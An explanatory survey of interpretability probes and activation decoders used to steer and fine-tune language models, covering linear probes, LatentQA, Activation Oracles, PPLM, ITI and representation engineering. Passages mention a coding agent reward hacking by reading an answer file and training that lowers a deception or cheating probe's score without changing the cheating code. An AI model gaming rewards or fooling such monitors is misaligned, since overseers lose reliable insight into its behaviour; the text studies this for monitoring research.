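# Using interpretability probes to train and steer language models

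## What is a probe, and how can it change a model?

A probe is a small model that detects a concept, such as sentiment or deception, from the internal activations of a neural network. Probes come from interpretability, the field that studies what neural networks learn and how they compute their outputs. Researchers first used probes only to measure networks, but probes can also help change them. A probe's output can be used to shift a language model's activations while the model writes, or it can be used in training as a loss, as a reward, or as a limit on what the model's answers depend on. Researchers have tried these methods on social bias, sentiment, persona, sycophancy (agreeing with users whatever the facts), hallucination and cheating on tasks. One concern about using probes in training is Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes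 a target.

### Layers and activations

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind today's chat assistants, each layer has two parts. Attention carries information from one token's position to another, and a small network, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), transforms the vector at each position separately. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) stresses that both parts add their results to a running vector, the residual stream. The vector at any layer is therefore the original token vector plus everything the layers so far have added. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

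An activation is the vector, usually several thousand numbers long, that a model computes at one layer for one token. The individual numbers are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Interpretability researchers therefore tend to look for concepts as directions in the space of activations.

### Fitting a linear probe

To build a probe for positive sentiment, a researcher collects texts labelled positive or negative, runs the language model on each, and saves the activation at a chosen layer, often at the last token. A linear probe gives each activation z the score v·z + b, where v is a direction, b is a constant, and v·z means multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and summing. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), turns the score into a probability that the text is positive. Logistic regression adjusts v and b to make the probabilities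 match the labels as closely as possible, leaving the language model's weights unchanged. The researcher then tests the probe on texts not used for fitting.

Probing is older than chat assistants. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces it to two 2015 papers that trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, named the classifiers "probes" and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a network. They tested them on image classifiers, including ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. A probe on ResNet-50's raw input got 99% of validation images wrong, but the error for probes on later layers fell almost continuously, to 31% at the last block measured. Alain and Bengio blocked any signal from the probes back into the network.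 They also raised the possibility of training a network to make certain layers useless to linear classifiers, and noted that probes used this way would be invasive.

As a two-dimensional example, suppose a sentiment probe has v = (0.6, 0.8) and b = −1, and the activation is z = (2, 1). The score is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 − 1 = 1.0, which the logistic function turns into a probability of 0.73 that the text is positive. Moving z by −2 along v gives (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), which lowers the score to −1.0 and the probability to 0.27. Because v has length 1, a step along it changes the score by exactly the size of the step.

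Moving the activation flips the probe's classification from positive to negative, but whether the model's behaviour changes depends on what the later layers compute from z. Suppose they use only 4z₁ − 3z₂. This equals 5 both before and after the move, so the model would write the same text. If they used z₁ + z₂ instead, the value would fall from 3 to 0.2, and the text might well change. The probe's score would be the same whichever combination the later layers used.

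### Difference of means and activation decoders

A simpler way to find v, which requires no fitting, is to subtract the average activation of the negative texts from the average activation of the positive texts. If the averages were (0.9, 1.2) for the positive texts and (0.3, 0.4) for the negative texts, this difference of means would be (0.6, 0.8), the direction in the example above. Setting b = −1 would put the dividing line midway between the two averages.

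Logistic regression and the difference of means can give different directions. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) describes a case in which texts also vary in a second feature, whose direction is not perpendicular to the concept's. Logistic regression tilts v away from the concept's direction so that the second feature doesn't interfere with the classification, while the difference of means stays on the concept's direction. The best direction for detecting a concept may therefore be a poor one to push the model's activations along.

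An activation decoder is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained several decoders, building on an earlier method called LatentQA. To ask about the activations another model produced from a film review, a researcher writes a prompt containing the number of the layer they came from, a few placeholder tokens and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?". The software rescales the activations to the length of the vectors at the placeholder positions after the decoder's second layer, then adds them to those vectors. The decoder replies in ordinary text. Training used about a million examples, including questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no classification, and prediction of the tokens before or after the ones that produced the activations.

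The builder of a linear probe has to choose beforehand the one question it will answer, which Belinkov counts among the main limits of probing. A decoder can take any question, but it also draws on a language model's own knowledge and ability to make inferences, so it may reconstruct the original text from the activations and guess the answer from that. Barez and colleagues report that recent studies found this failure to be severe and widespread in existing decoders. A linear probe has little capacity to make such inferences itself.

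### How training changes a model

A model's activations vary from text to text, but its weights, the numbers that determine how it computes those activations, stay fixed until someone trains it. Training uses a loss, a number that is low when the model does what its developers want. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, how much the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and training moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Software computes the gradient by working backward from the loss through the layers. It can also work backward through a probe, because the gradient of v·z + b with respect to z is v, and then continue to the weights that produced z.

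Fine-tuning means continuing to train a trained model on a smaller, more specific dataset. Updating every weight takes a lot of memory and compute, so many researchers use low-rank adapters (LoRA). They freeze the original weights and train a small correction to each chosen weight matrix, written as the product of two thin matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has almost 17 million entries, while the two thin matrices for a rank-16 correction have about 131,000 in total. Removing the adapter restores the original model.

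Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the loss falls as the model raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, with both probabilities measured against the starting model's. DPO does not need a separate model to score answers.

Reinforcement learning trains a model without example answers to copy. The model writes several answers, a scoring procedure gives each one a number called the reward, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable. This can move the model far from ordinary language, so developers usually subtract a penalty for drift from the starting model, called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To calculate it, they compare the probability of a text under the current model with its probability under the starting model, and average the logarithm of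 that ratio over text the current model writes. The KL divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities.

### Four ways for a probe to act on a model

**Pushing activations during generation.** This is the lightest intervention because it leaves the weights unchanged. At a chosen layer, software replaces each activation z with z + αv, where α sets the strength and sign of the push; the example above used α = −2. A company could use this to nudge its customer-service chatbot towards a calmer tone, then turn it off when no longer needed. Researchers call this steering, though they also use the term for training weights to produce the same change in the activations.

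A developer can use a probe as a **differentiable loss on the weights** by adding its score, or some function of it, to the ordinary training loss, multiplied by a number that sets its importance. The gradient passes back through the probe and changes the model's weights beneath it. A publisher fine-tuning a reading tutor for children might add the score of a probe for violent content, so that training lowers that score. Because the change is in the weights, the finished tutor needs no intervention while it runs.

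In reinforcement learning, a probe's score can be used as a scalar reward, which is just a number attached to an answer. For example, a coding assistant might practise on programming exercises and earn a reward when its code passes the tests. If a probe detects reward hacking (earning the reward in a way its designers did not intend, such as reading the answer file), the developer can subtract the probe's score from the reward.

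The difference from a loss is where gradients flow. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the interpretability company Goodfire, splits the training signal into two terms. The first changes which answers the model tends to write, and it is the only term left when the score is detached, meaning that no gradient flows through it. When the score is attached, a second term also changes the activations the model computes for any given answer, which can lower the score of a piece of cheating code without changing the code.

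**A penalty on what the answer depends on.** The losses and rewards just described limit expression, which is how far a concept is present in a model's outputs or activations. Fel and colleagues distinguish this from reliance, which is how far an answer depends on the concept. In their example, a model that screens résumés may represent an applicant's gender, and a probe may easily read it, but the applicant's score should not change with it. The penalty measures how much the score changes when an activation moves along the gender direction, and training reduces the square of that change. One version replaces the applicant's gender coordinate with another applicant's and compares the scores before and after.

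In the two-dimensional example, later layers that compute 4z₁ − 3z₂ do not rely on v, since 4 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.8 = 0. A probe on z can still detect the concept. However, such a penalty works only as well as v isolates the concept. If moving along v also changes an applicant's apparent work experience, training will suppress some of the model's use of work experience too.

### Readable, used and causally effective

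A successful probe shows that a concept can be read from the activations, but even this needs checking, because a probe can learn things that the network never did. Alain and Bengio found that passing a standard set of handwritten digits through the random layers of an untrained network cut a probe's error from 8% to 2%. As a control, John Hewitt and Percy Liang, whose work Belinkov reviews, proposed training a second probe on arbitrary word labels and subtracting its accuracy from that of the real probe. The difference tended to remain large for linear probes but was often smaller for more complex ones, a sign that the complex probes had memorised their training data.

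Whether the model uses the concept is a separate question, and one way to test it is to remove the concept from the activations. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar et al., 2020) did this by subtracting from each activation its component along a probe's direction, repeating the step with newly fitted probes, and measuring how much worse the language model's predictions became. (In the example above, z·v = 2, so the step of −2 along v is one such subtraction.) Removing a property that probes could read very well did not always do much harm. By contrast, Belinkov describes a 2018 experiment in which Mario Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe's gradients to adjust a language model's activations for singular and plural, and the model got better at matching verbs to their subjects. The two results are compatible if models use some readable properties and ignore others. But a harmless removal doesn't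 prove that the model ignores the property, since Barez and colleagues point out that the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere.

For steering, the most important claim is that changing the concept changes the model's behaviour, and whether it does can depend heavily on the direction chosen. Marks and Tegmark fitted truth probes on sentences of the form "The city of X is in Y", then had LLaMA-2-13B label statements about Spanish vocabulary as true or false. While the model processed a false statement, they added the probe's direction to its activations, scaled so that the probe would score the average false statement like the average true one. On their measure, 0 means that this had no effect and 1 means that the model labelled false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. The logistic-regression direction scored 0.13 and the difference-of-means direction 0.77,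 although the two probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well. In the larger LLaMA-2-70B, the scores were 0.55 and 0.58, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the model.

Pushing along a direction can also change a model's behaviour when the direction is unreliable as a probe. Marks and Tegmark computed another difference of means from text unrelated to truth, contrasting likely with unlikely final words. The resulting direction detected truth worse than chance on some sets of statements, yet pushing along it in the 13B model scored 0.70. The Spanish statements favour this direction because the true ones also tend to be much more probable (a correlation of 0.95), so the push may have worked through probability instead of truth.

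## How does a natural-language decoder become a training loss?

A linear probe scores one concept, and a developer who wants to train with it must first collect labelled examples of that concept. With an activation decoder, the developer can instead write the goal as a question and an answer. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026; first version 2024) trained such a decoder in *LatentQA*, which is also their name for the question-answering task. They then fixed the answer they wanted and trained the model whose activations the decoder reads, so that the decoder would be more likely to give that answer. They call this training method Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT).

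### Decoders without training

Two methods from 2024 already used a language model as a decoder without training it to decode. The first was Patchscopes, by Asma Ghandeharioun and colleagues. As Barez and colleagues describe it, a researcher runs the model on a text and saves one activation. The researcher then runs the model on a second prompt, such as "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?", and replaces the activation at the question mark with the saved one. If the saved activation came from the words "United Kingdom", the model may continue the pattern with that name. A different second prompt could get the model to name the country's largest city. The second method, SelfIE, by Haozhe Chen, Carl Vondrick and Chengzhi Mao, also inserts an activation into a prompt that asks for an interpretation.

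In both methods, the researcher inserts an activation from the middle of a model at a point where the vectors are normally different. The model never processed such input during training, so its answers can be poor even when the activation contains the information. Pan and colleagues call these methods brittle for this reason. Their decoder also starts as a copy of the target model, the one whose activations it will read, but they then train the copy on activations with known descriptions.

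### Making activations with known descriptions

People can't tell what an activation means by looking at it, so Pan and colleagues made the target model behave in ways they had chosen beforehand. Each training item starts with a control, which is an instruction such as to act like a pirate, followed by a stimulus, which is an ordinary user message such as "What color is the sky?". Because the instruction is known, it is easy to write a question and its correct answer, such as "How will the assistant speak?" and "Like a pirate". Other questions are about what the instruction implies. For example, if the control is to show triumphant hubris, a question might be how the model would talk about past difficulties.

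OpenAI's o1-preview wrote most of this material, including the assistant's replies, because it followed the controls better than the target model did. Of the finished dataset's 16,732 items, 4,670 give the model a goal, 3,359 give it a persona, and 8,703 put information, such as a story about space, into its context.

Activations from the control's tokens would make the task too easy. Layers only add to the residual stream, so the activation for the word "pirate" still contains the original vector for "pirate", and a decoder could learn only to find that word. For part of the data, Pan and colleagues therefore hide the control's activations and give the decoder only those from the stimulus. These still contain traces of the instruction because attention carries information forward from earlier tokens. The full training mix has activations from the control alone, from the stimulus alone, and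 from the stimulus together with the reply. In early experiments without such measures, the decoder often failed on new material.

### The decoder's loss

In their main experiments, Pan and colleagues run the target model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on a prompt and save the activations at layer 15, about halfway through the model. A typical prompt gives around 50 vectors of 4,096 numbers each. They then give the decoder a prompt with one placeholder token per vector, followed by the question, and replace the placeholders' vectors at layer 0 with the saved activations.

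Pan and colleagues chose these layers by training decoders for 25 combinations of read and write layers. Reading from layer 15 and writing into layer 0 gave the lowest test loss (1.013), though writing into layer 7 was almost as good (1.017). The worst combination, reading from layer 0 and writing into layer 30, gave 1.564. The researchers' explanation is that the middle layers hold the richest information about meaning, and writing into layer 0 leaves the decoder the most layers to process it.

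Let Z be the saved activations, q the question, and a₁, a₂, … the tokens of the correct answer. The decoder's loss is

L(φ) = −Σᵢ log p_φ(aᵢ | Z, q, a₁ … aᵢ₋₁),

where φ stands for the decoder's trainable weights and p_φ is the probability it gives to each answer token after seeing the activations, the question and the answer so far. This is the usual loss for training a language model on text, called cross-entropy, with activations added to the input. If the decoder gave the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the probability of the whole answer would be 0.36 and the loss would be −log 0.36, or about 1.02. Training lowers the loss by adjusting a rank-32 LoRA adapter on the decoder's attention and MLP layers. The target model stays as it was.

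### Reversing the direction of training

To change the target model, Pan and colleagues freeze the decoder and choose both the question and the answer. In their introductory example, the question is whether an activation is biased, and the answer is "No". The loss has the same form as before, but now the activations Z can change. The gradient of the loss with respect to Z gives the direction that makes "No" less probable, so moving Z the opposite way makes it more probable.

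A developer could apply such steps to the activations while the model writes, as in ordinary steering, but every use of the model would then require running the decoder too. Pan and colleagues avoid this cost by continuing the gradient back into the target model's weights. If θ stands for those weights, the chain rule gives

∂L/∂θ = (∂L/∂Z) · (∂Z/∂θ).

Backpropagating through the decoder gives the first factor, and continuing through the target model's lower layers gives the second. The trainable weights are a rank-8 LoRA adapter on layers 0 to 15 of the target. The paper calls this steering, but its control method is fine-tuning with a differentiable loss. After training, the developer can run the fine-tuned model without the decoder.

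Pan and colleagues tried two versions. One computes the loss from layer 15 only, and the other computes it from each layer in turn, from 0 to 15, updating the weights as it goes. They used the second because it performed better, even though the decoder had been trained only on activations from layer 15.

The answer "No" is also a simplification. In the experiments, the decoder itself wrote the answers used as training targets, so that they would resemble those it had learned to give. To reduce bias, Pan and colleagues first instructed the target model to answer with as few stereotypes as possible and saved the resulting activations. They then asked the decoder fifteen fixed questions about these activations, such as what the assistant's overall demeanour is, and kept its answers (here, that the demeanour is open and inclusive). Finally, they ran the target model on ordinary requests from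 Dolly, a public collection of instructions, and trained it until the activations for those requests made the decoder likely to give the same answers.

In effect, this trains an instruction into the model's weights and uses the decoder to measure progress. A simpler method would skip the decoder and train the model, without the instruction, to reproduce the text it writes when given the instruction. Comparing the two would show how much the decoder contributes. In the bias experiments, the fine-tuning baselines instead learned from a separate set of biased and unbiased sentences. The method as described also has no penalty for drift from the original model, so nothing in the loss protects the model's other abilities.

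### How the gradient differs from a linear probe's

A linear probe can supply a loss in the same way. If a developer wants a text to register as negative on the sentiment probe from the earlier example, with v = (0.6, 0.8), a suitable loss is −log(1 − p), where p is the probability of positive sentiment. The gradient of this loss with respect to z is p·v, which is 0.73v at a score of 1.0 and 0.27v at a score of −1.0. The gradient shrinks as the text becomes more negative, but its direction is the same for every token of every text.

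A decoder's gradient depends on the activations already present, as well as on the question and answer, so it can differ from one token to the next. For example, suppose a concept is present whenever z₁ and z₂ have the same sign, and a decoder scores it as z₁ × z₂. The activations (2, 1) and (−2, −1) both score 2. The gradient is (z₂, z₁), which is (1, 2) for the first activation and (−1, −2) for the second. Subtracting half its own gradient from each activation gives (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), and both scores fall to zero. But applying the first activation's step to the second would move it to (−2.5, −2) and raise its score to 5.

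Pan and colleagues suspect that social bias is a concept of this kind, though they don't test that directly. A small nonlinear probe could also handle the example above. The decoder's more distinctive advantage is that the developer can describe the target in words. In one of Pan and colleagues' examples, a model promotes veganism when a user asks for help with a dish. A linear probe for this goal would need its own labelled examples, while the same decoder can supply a loss for this goal, a persona or a tone of voice.

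A decoder takes much more computation than a linear probe. Scoring an activation with a linear probe takes about 4,096 multiplications, whereas each question to the decoder requires a forward and a backward pass through a model with eight billion parameters. The decoder also has to be trained first, which in this case was done on four A100 graphics processors. The probe's direction v is also easier to examine than the decoder's gradient. A researcher can compare v with other directions or subtract it from the activations, while the gradient results from billions of weights. The method also depends on how accurately the decoder reads activations, because its mistakes carry over into the gradient.

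### How well the decoder reads

In one test, Pan and colleagues told the target model to pretend to be a famous person or fictional character, then gave it ordinary requests that did not mention the persona. The decoder received activations only from the user's part of the conversation. It answered questions such as "What is the assistant's persona?", and GPT-4 used its answers to pick a name from a list of 25. An easier list mixed fictional characters, scientists and political figures, while a harder one contained only scientists. None of the personas had appeared in the decoder's training.

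The decoder for the 8B model identified 100% of the easy personas and 92% of the hard ones. Smaller models reading their own activations did worse, with a 3B model identifying 96% and 88%, and a 1B model only 30% and 12%. The baselines were SelfIE and GPT-4. GPT-4 guessed the persona from the full conversation, including the replies. In the main comparison, LIT beat GPT-4 by 18.7 percentage points on the hard list and 2.7 on the easy one, and it beat SelfIE by more than 75 points on both. The ranking was the same for hard personas on Gemma-3-4b-it, where LIT identified 80%, GPT-4 76% and SelfIE 16%.

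This is good evidence that the decoder uses the activations, because the five requests were the same for every persona and their text could not reveal the answer. But the hidden instruction contained the persona's name, and attention could carry that name forward to the user's tokens. The decoder may have recovered a word from earlier in the context without recovering any information about how the model would behave.

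The other main test measured how well each method could recover facts, such as the sport an athlete plays, from only the activations of a phrase containing the athlete's name. Over six kinds of fact, LIT averaged 70%, Patchscopes 32% and linear probes 38%, though linear probes did better than LIT on athletes' positions. The comparison with linear probes is weaker than it looks because Pan and colleagues took the probe figures from the Patchscopes paper instead of fitting their own probes.

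Pan and colleagues also measured the decoder's loss on 500 new controls. The loss fell as model size increased from 1B to 70B parameters, and as the training data increased from a quarter of the items to all of them.

### Reading the activation or answering from memory

The decoder could pass the fact test by reconstructing the text and guessing the fact from it. A decoder that recovers the name LeBron James can answer that he plays basketball whether or not the target model has learned this. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) examined this possibility in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* They use "privileged information" to mean information that an observer can get from a model's internals but not from its input or by prompting it.

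Li and colleagues repeated the test on a Llama 3.1 model of the same size and added a baseline without activations, in which an ordinary copy of the model received the original phrase and the question as text. The table gives the results in per cent, with Pan and colleagues' test in the first three columns and Li and colleagues' repeat in the last two.

| Fact | LIT | Patchscopes | Linear probe | LIT, repeat | Text only, repeat |
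|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 87 | 24 | 18 | 79 | 82 |
| Food's country | 69 | 36 | 5 | 45 | 58 |
| Athlete's position | 65 | 51 | 76 | 66 | 59 |
| Athlete's sport | 90 | 29 | 54 | 84 | 76 |
| Product's company | 72 | 28 | 59 | 67 | 67 |
| Star's constellation | 39 | 25 | 18 | 41 | 43 |
| Average | 70 | 32 | 38 | 64 | 64 |

On average, the decoder did no better than a model that only read the phrase. On a second model, Ministral-8B, this text-only baseline scored 68% and the decoder 61%. A high score on this test is therefore no evidence that the decoder does more than reconstruct the text, though these results do not prove that it does reconstruct it.

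Li and colleagues then trained a separate model on 8.8 million web passages to reconstruct input text from its layer-15 activations. When they gave an ordinary Llama model these reconstructions of the test phrases, along with the questions, its average accuracy was again 64%. So the activations contain enough of the input text to explain all of the decoder's success on these facts.

A better test needs facts that the target model knows and the decoder does not. Li and colleagues invented people with attributes such as favourite foods, sports and drinks, and fine-tuned a target model on their biographies. They then gave the target model only the people's names and asked the decoder for the facts. When the facts could be guessed from the names, such as a likely country of origin, LIT got 72% of the countries right. This fell to 3% when they shuffled the facts among the people. When they used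 made-up fantasy names and facts, LIT scored zero on all six attributes.

They also fine-tuned decoders on the fantasy people. When the target model contained information about these people, LIT averaged 24% accuracy. When it contained none, LIT averaged 27%, although a faithful decoder would have had nothing to report. Both scores are modest, since each attribute had at most ten possible values and guessing would be right at least a tenth of the time. But the decoder did no better when the target model contained the information, which strongly suggests that the decoder's answers came from its own training.

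The zero score is harder to interpret. In the version with at most ten values, a linear probe fitted directly to the activations averaged only 25%, about the same as LIT. The target model may not have put much information about favourite foods into its activations while only reading a name, in which case even a perfect decoder would fail.

### Activation Oracles and the replies to the doubt

Karvonen and colleagues designed the training for their Activation Oracles (December 2025) with this doubt in mind. Of their million examples, only 64,000 came from the LatentQA data, while 336,000 were for classification and 600,000 for token prediction. Most of the classification examples gave the decoder a single activation, because with a full sequence of activations it can often reconstruct the text and answer from the text instead. They also took activations from three depths of the target model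 instead of one.

Karvonen and colleagues also changed how the activations enter the decoder. Pan and colleagues had replaced the placeholder vectors with the activations. When Karvonen and colleagues tried this, the vectors being replaced grew during training, becoming 20 times longer when the replacement happened after the first layer and 100,000 times longer when it happened after the second. They solved this by adding the activations to the placeholder vectors instead.

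The decoders could answer yes-or-no questions of kinds they hadn't been trained on, while untrained models scored close to chance. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used the same recipe to train a decoder for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On three such tasks, it scored 93% at identifying languages, 85% on news topics and 84% on singular versus plural, where guessing would give 50%. But the answers to all of these questions are in the text, so the scores are weak evidence about whether the decoders can access privileged information.

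Karvonen and colleagues replied more directly by rebuilding the test with invented people and shuffled facts. They trained the decoder only on activations from the original model, then used it to read activations from a copy fine-tuned on the invented biographies. With three open-weight models, accuracy rose from about 5% for an untrained decoder to about 14% with the full training data. With Claude Haiku 3.5, it reached 35%. Since the decoder had never seen these facts and the prompt contained only a name, some information must have come from the activations. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the low scores partly reflect how the target models stored the facts. These models answered over 80% of open-ended questions about the people correctly, but did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts.

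*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) provides a cleaner argument against the reconstruction explanation. It uses a related kind of decoder, which learns to describe activations well enough that they can be reconstructed from the description. The experiment compared three fine-tuned versions of one base model, each trained to hint at a different secret word without saying it. All three processed the same text, yet the decoder gave a different answer for each. A decoder that only recovered the text would have given the same answer each time. This shows that decoders can get information about the weights through the activations, but not how often LIT or an Activation Oracle does so.

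Decoders are still unreliable, and Karvonen and colleagues report that theirs often guess wrongly and seldom express doubt. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) puts the accuracy of free-text answers at 22% for decoders of Gemma-2-9B and 43% for Gemma-3-27B. Some of the wrong answers repeated a word from the question or from the text the target model had read. Attempts to fix these faults through better training have had limited success so far. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) used text the target model had written, gave the decoder activations from more layers, and improved both the conversational data and the way activations enter the decoder. They describe the gains in capability as marginal, although the decoders became noticeably more pleasant to use.

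*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) trains a decoder by preference optimisation, with a language model judging whether the descriptions preserve the gist and details of the source text. A decoder could score very well by reconstructing the text perfectly. That may be the wrong skill for a training loss, because a developer wants to change what the model does with a text.

### Does successful steering prove faithful reading?

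Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their decoder may hallucinate, but they argue that a hallucinating decoder could not do well on the reading tests, and that the decoder must understand a concept well enough if its gradient can steer a model towards a different answer. Li and colleagues' results undermine the first argument for the fact test, though less so for the hidden personas.

The second reason is partly convincing. If the decoder ignored the activations and answered entirely from memory, changing Z would not change the probability of any answer, so the gradient would be zero and training on it would not change the target model. Since Pan and colleagues used the gradient to change persona, sentiment and bias, their decoder must respond to something in the activations.

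A decoder that merely recovers text could still steer a model. Suppose it answers "unbiased" whenever the activations resemble those of a model that has just read an instruction to avoid stereotypes. Its gradient would push the target model's activations towards that state, and the model would probably then behave as if it had read the instruction. Pan and colleagues' procedure fits this account well, because the answers they train towards come from activations of exactly such an instruction. The steering could succeed even if the decoder could not find biases that no instruction had mentioned.

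Steering also requires less accuracy than reading activations. Someone reading an activation needs the answer to be true of that activation, while a training loss combines gradients from many texts, so errors that point in different directions partly cancel out. Marks and Tegmark's truth experiments are a precedent, since one of their directions detected truth unreliably but still strongly changed the model's answers.

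Researchers could test whether decoders that read more accurately also steer better by using decoders of different quality as losses for the same goal. Pan and colleagues already trained decoders on a quarter and a half of their data for the scaling experiment, so the comparison would need little new setup. It would work best with a reading test that a decoder cannot pass by reconstructing text, such as one using the fine-tuned models with different secret words.

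## How do probes steer attributes such as sentiment, persona and truthfulness?

Five years before LatentQA, researchers steered text with the gradient of a much simpler probe. Later methods replaced the gradient with a fixed direction. This takes less compute, but the same direction has to work for every text the model writes.

### Gradients from a classifier at every token

In *Plug and Play Language Models*, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) steered a 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, without changing its weights. For sentiment, they trained a one-layer classifier on film reviews. For topics such as the military or religion, they needed only a list of words. Their score for a topic was the logarithm of the total probability that GPT-2 gave to the listed words as the next token.

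The method (PPLM) changes the keys and values, which are vectors that attention computes for each token and stores for use at later tokens. Let H stand for the stored vectors and a for the desired attribute. Before each new token, the software starts with a change ΔH of zero and repeats this step three to ten times:

ΔH ← ΔH + α · g / ‖g‖^γ, where g = ∇ log p(a | H + ΔH).

Here α is the step size, and γ controls how much the gradient's length affects the step (at γ = 1, every step has length α). The model then uses H + ΔH to compute the next token's probabilities.

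Following this gradient alone soon produces unnatural text that satisfies the classifier. To prevent this, Dathathri and colleagues added a KL penalty for drift from the original model's predictions and sampled each token from a blend of the steered and original probabilities. They could also generate several passages and keep the one the classifier scored highest. Human raters judged whether the passages had the desired sentiment and rated their fluency from 1 to 5.

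| Version | Desired sentiment (%) | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 unchanged | 19.3 | 3.54 |
| Best of several passages, no steering | 41.5 | 3.65 |
| Steering, one passage | 39.6 | 2.79 |
| Steering, best of several passages | 73.7 | 3.29 |

For sentiment, using the classifier only to choose among unsteered passages worked about as well as steering with its gradient, and did not reduce fluency. Combining the two worked much better than either alone. For topics, steering raised the share of passages on topic from 11.1% to 46.9%, while choosing raised it only to 15.8%. GPT-2 often writes a negative passage by chance but seldom writes about a given topic, so there was usually no on-topic passage to choose.

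### Shifting attention heads towards truthful answers

PPLM is slow because generating each token takes several forward and backward passes. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by adding fixed vectors. Its method, ITI, acts on attention heads, which work in parallel within an attention layer and each add a vector to the residual stream.

They fitted a separate linear probe to each head of LLaMA-7B, using true and false answers from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Many of the probes did no better than guessing, but the best one classified 83.3% of held-out answers correctly. ITI selects the K heads with the most accurate probes and leaves the others alone. At every new token, it changes the output x of each selected head to

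x + ασθ,

where θ is a direction associated with truthful answers and σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along it. The researchers settled on 48 heads and strengths of 15 to 20, so the shift in each head is 15 to 20 standard deviations. Since the added vector is always the same, a developer can store it in the model's bias terms, the constants that each layer adds anyway, and it then costs nothing to run.

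The main score multiplies the share of answers that are true by the share that are informative, because a model could otherwise get full marks by always replying "I have no comment". ITI raised this score from 30.5% to 42.3% for LLaMA-7B and from 32.5% to 65.1% for Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions. But when each method could use only 5% of the questions, putting example answers in the prompt brought LLaMA-7B to 49.5%, compared with 43.5% for ITI and 36.1% for supervised fine-tuning. Using ITI together with the examples gave 51.4%.

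### Adding a direction or training the model to imitate it

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, looked for directions using pairs of contrasting prompts. To find one for honesty, for example, they ran a model on the same text under an instruction to be honest and an instruction to be dishonest, then subtracted one activation from the other. Their "reading vector" v is the first principal component of many such differences, the direction along which they vary most. The researchers used it to change an activation z in three ways:

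- z ± v, which strengthens or weakens the concept;
- z + sign(z·v)v, which pushes the activation further towards whichever side it is already on;
- z − (z·v / ‖v‖²)v, which removes the component along v.

Zou and colleagues got much stronger control by replacing the fixed v with a "contrast vector", which they calculated afresh for each input by running it under both instructions and subtracting the activations. This takes extra computation every time someone uses the model, so they also trained low-rank adapters to reproduce the effect, a method they called LoRRA. For a training text x, the loss at one layer is

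L = ‖R_θ(x) − [R₀(x) + αc + βv]‖, where c = R₀(x⁺) − R₀(x⁻).

R₀ gives the activations of the frozen original model, and R_θ gives those of the copy being trained. The texts x⁺ and x⁻ are versions of x with opposite instructions, and α and β set the strengths of the contrast vector c and the optional reading vector v. The training target is the original model's activations plus these scaled vectors. LatentQA's control method also trains adapters, but it gets its gradient from a decoder instead of a target activation.

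The best-known early scores for representation engineering measure how well concepts can be read from a model's activations, rather than how well they can be steered. Zou and colleagues tested the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2-Chat on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions. Selecting the answer the model rated most probable gave 29.9% accuracy, while selecting the answer that scored highest along a reading vector gave 69.8%. They warned that a direction that reads a concept well may not control it.

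### Why the best detector can be a poor steering direction

A two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose that adding a concept to a text moves its activation by (1, 0) on average, so the concept affects only the first coordinate. Activations also vary for other reasons, and the noise in the two coordinates has variance 1 each and a correlation of 0.9.

The second coordinate carries no information about the concept, but it is a good guide to the noise in the first. A detector can therefore subtract most of the noise by computing z₁ − 0.9z₂. If Σ is the noise's covariance matrix and μ is the shift the concept causes, the best linear detector points along

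Σ⁻¹μ ∝ (1, −0.9).

This reduces the noise variance from 1 to 1 + 0.81 − 1.62 = 0.19, while the concept still changes the score by 1. With normally distributed noise and equally common classes, accuracy rises from 69% using z₁ alone to 87%.

The cosine between this direction and the true shift is 1/√1.81, or about 0.74. To raise the detector's score by 1, as the concept would, a developer pushing along (1, −0.9) has to move the activation by about (0.55, −0.50). This moves the first coordinate only about half as far as the concept would, and it also moves the second, which the concept does not affect. If later layers read the concept from z₁, the steering is too weak, and anything they compute from z₂ changes as a side effect. With enough data, the difference of means recovers the true shift (1, 0).

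ITI allows a fair comparison of steering directions (θ) because Li and colleagues tuned the strength separately for each one. On LLaMA-7B, the score was 30.5% without steering, 31.2% with a random direction, 34.8% with the probes' directions, and 42.3% with the difference of means. The probes had found the right heads, but steering along their directions produced only about a third of the improvement that the difference of means did. In Marks and Tegmark's truth experiments, the difference of means also beat the probe direction in one model, but the two performed almost equally in a larger one.

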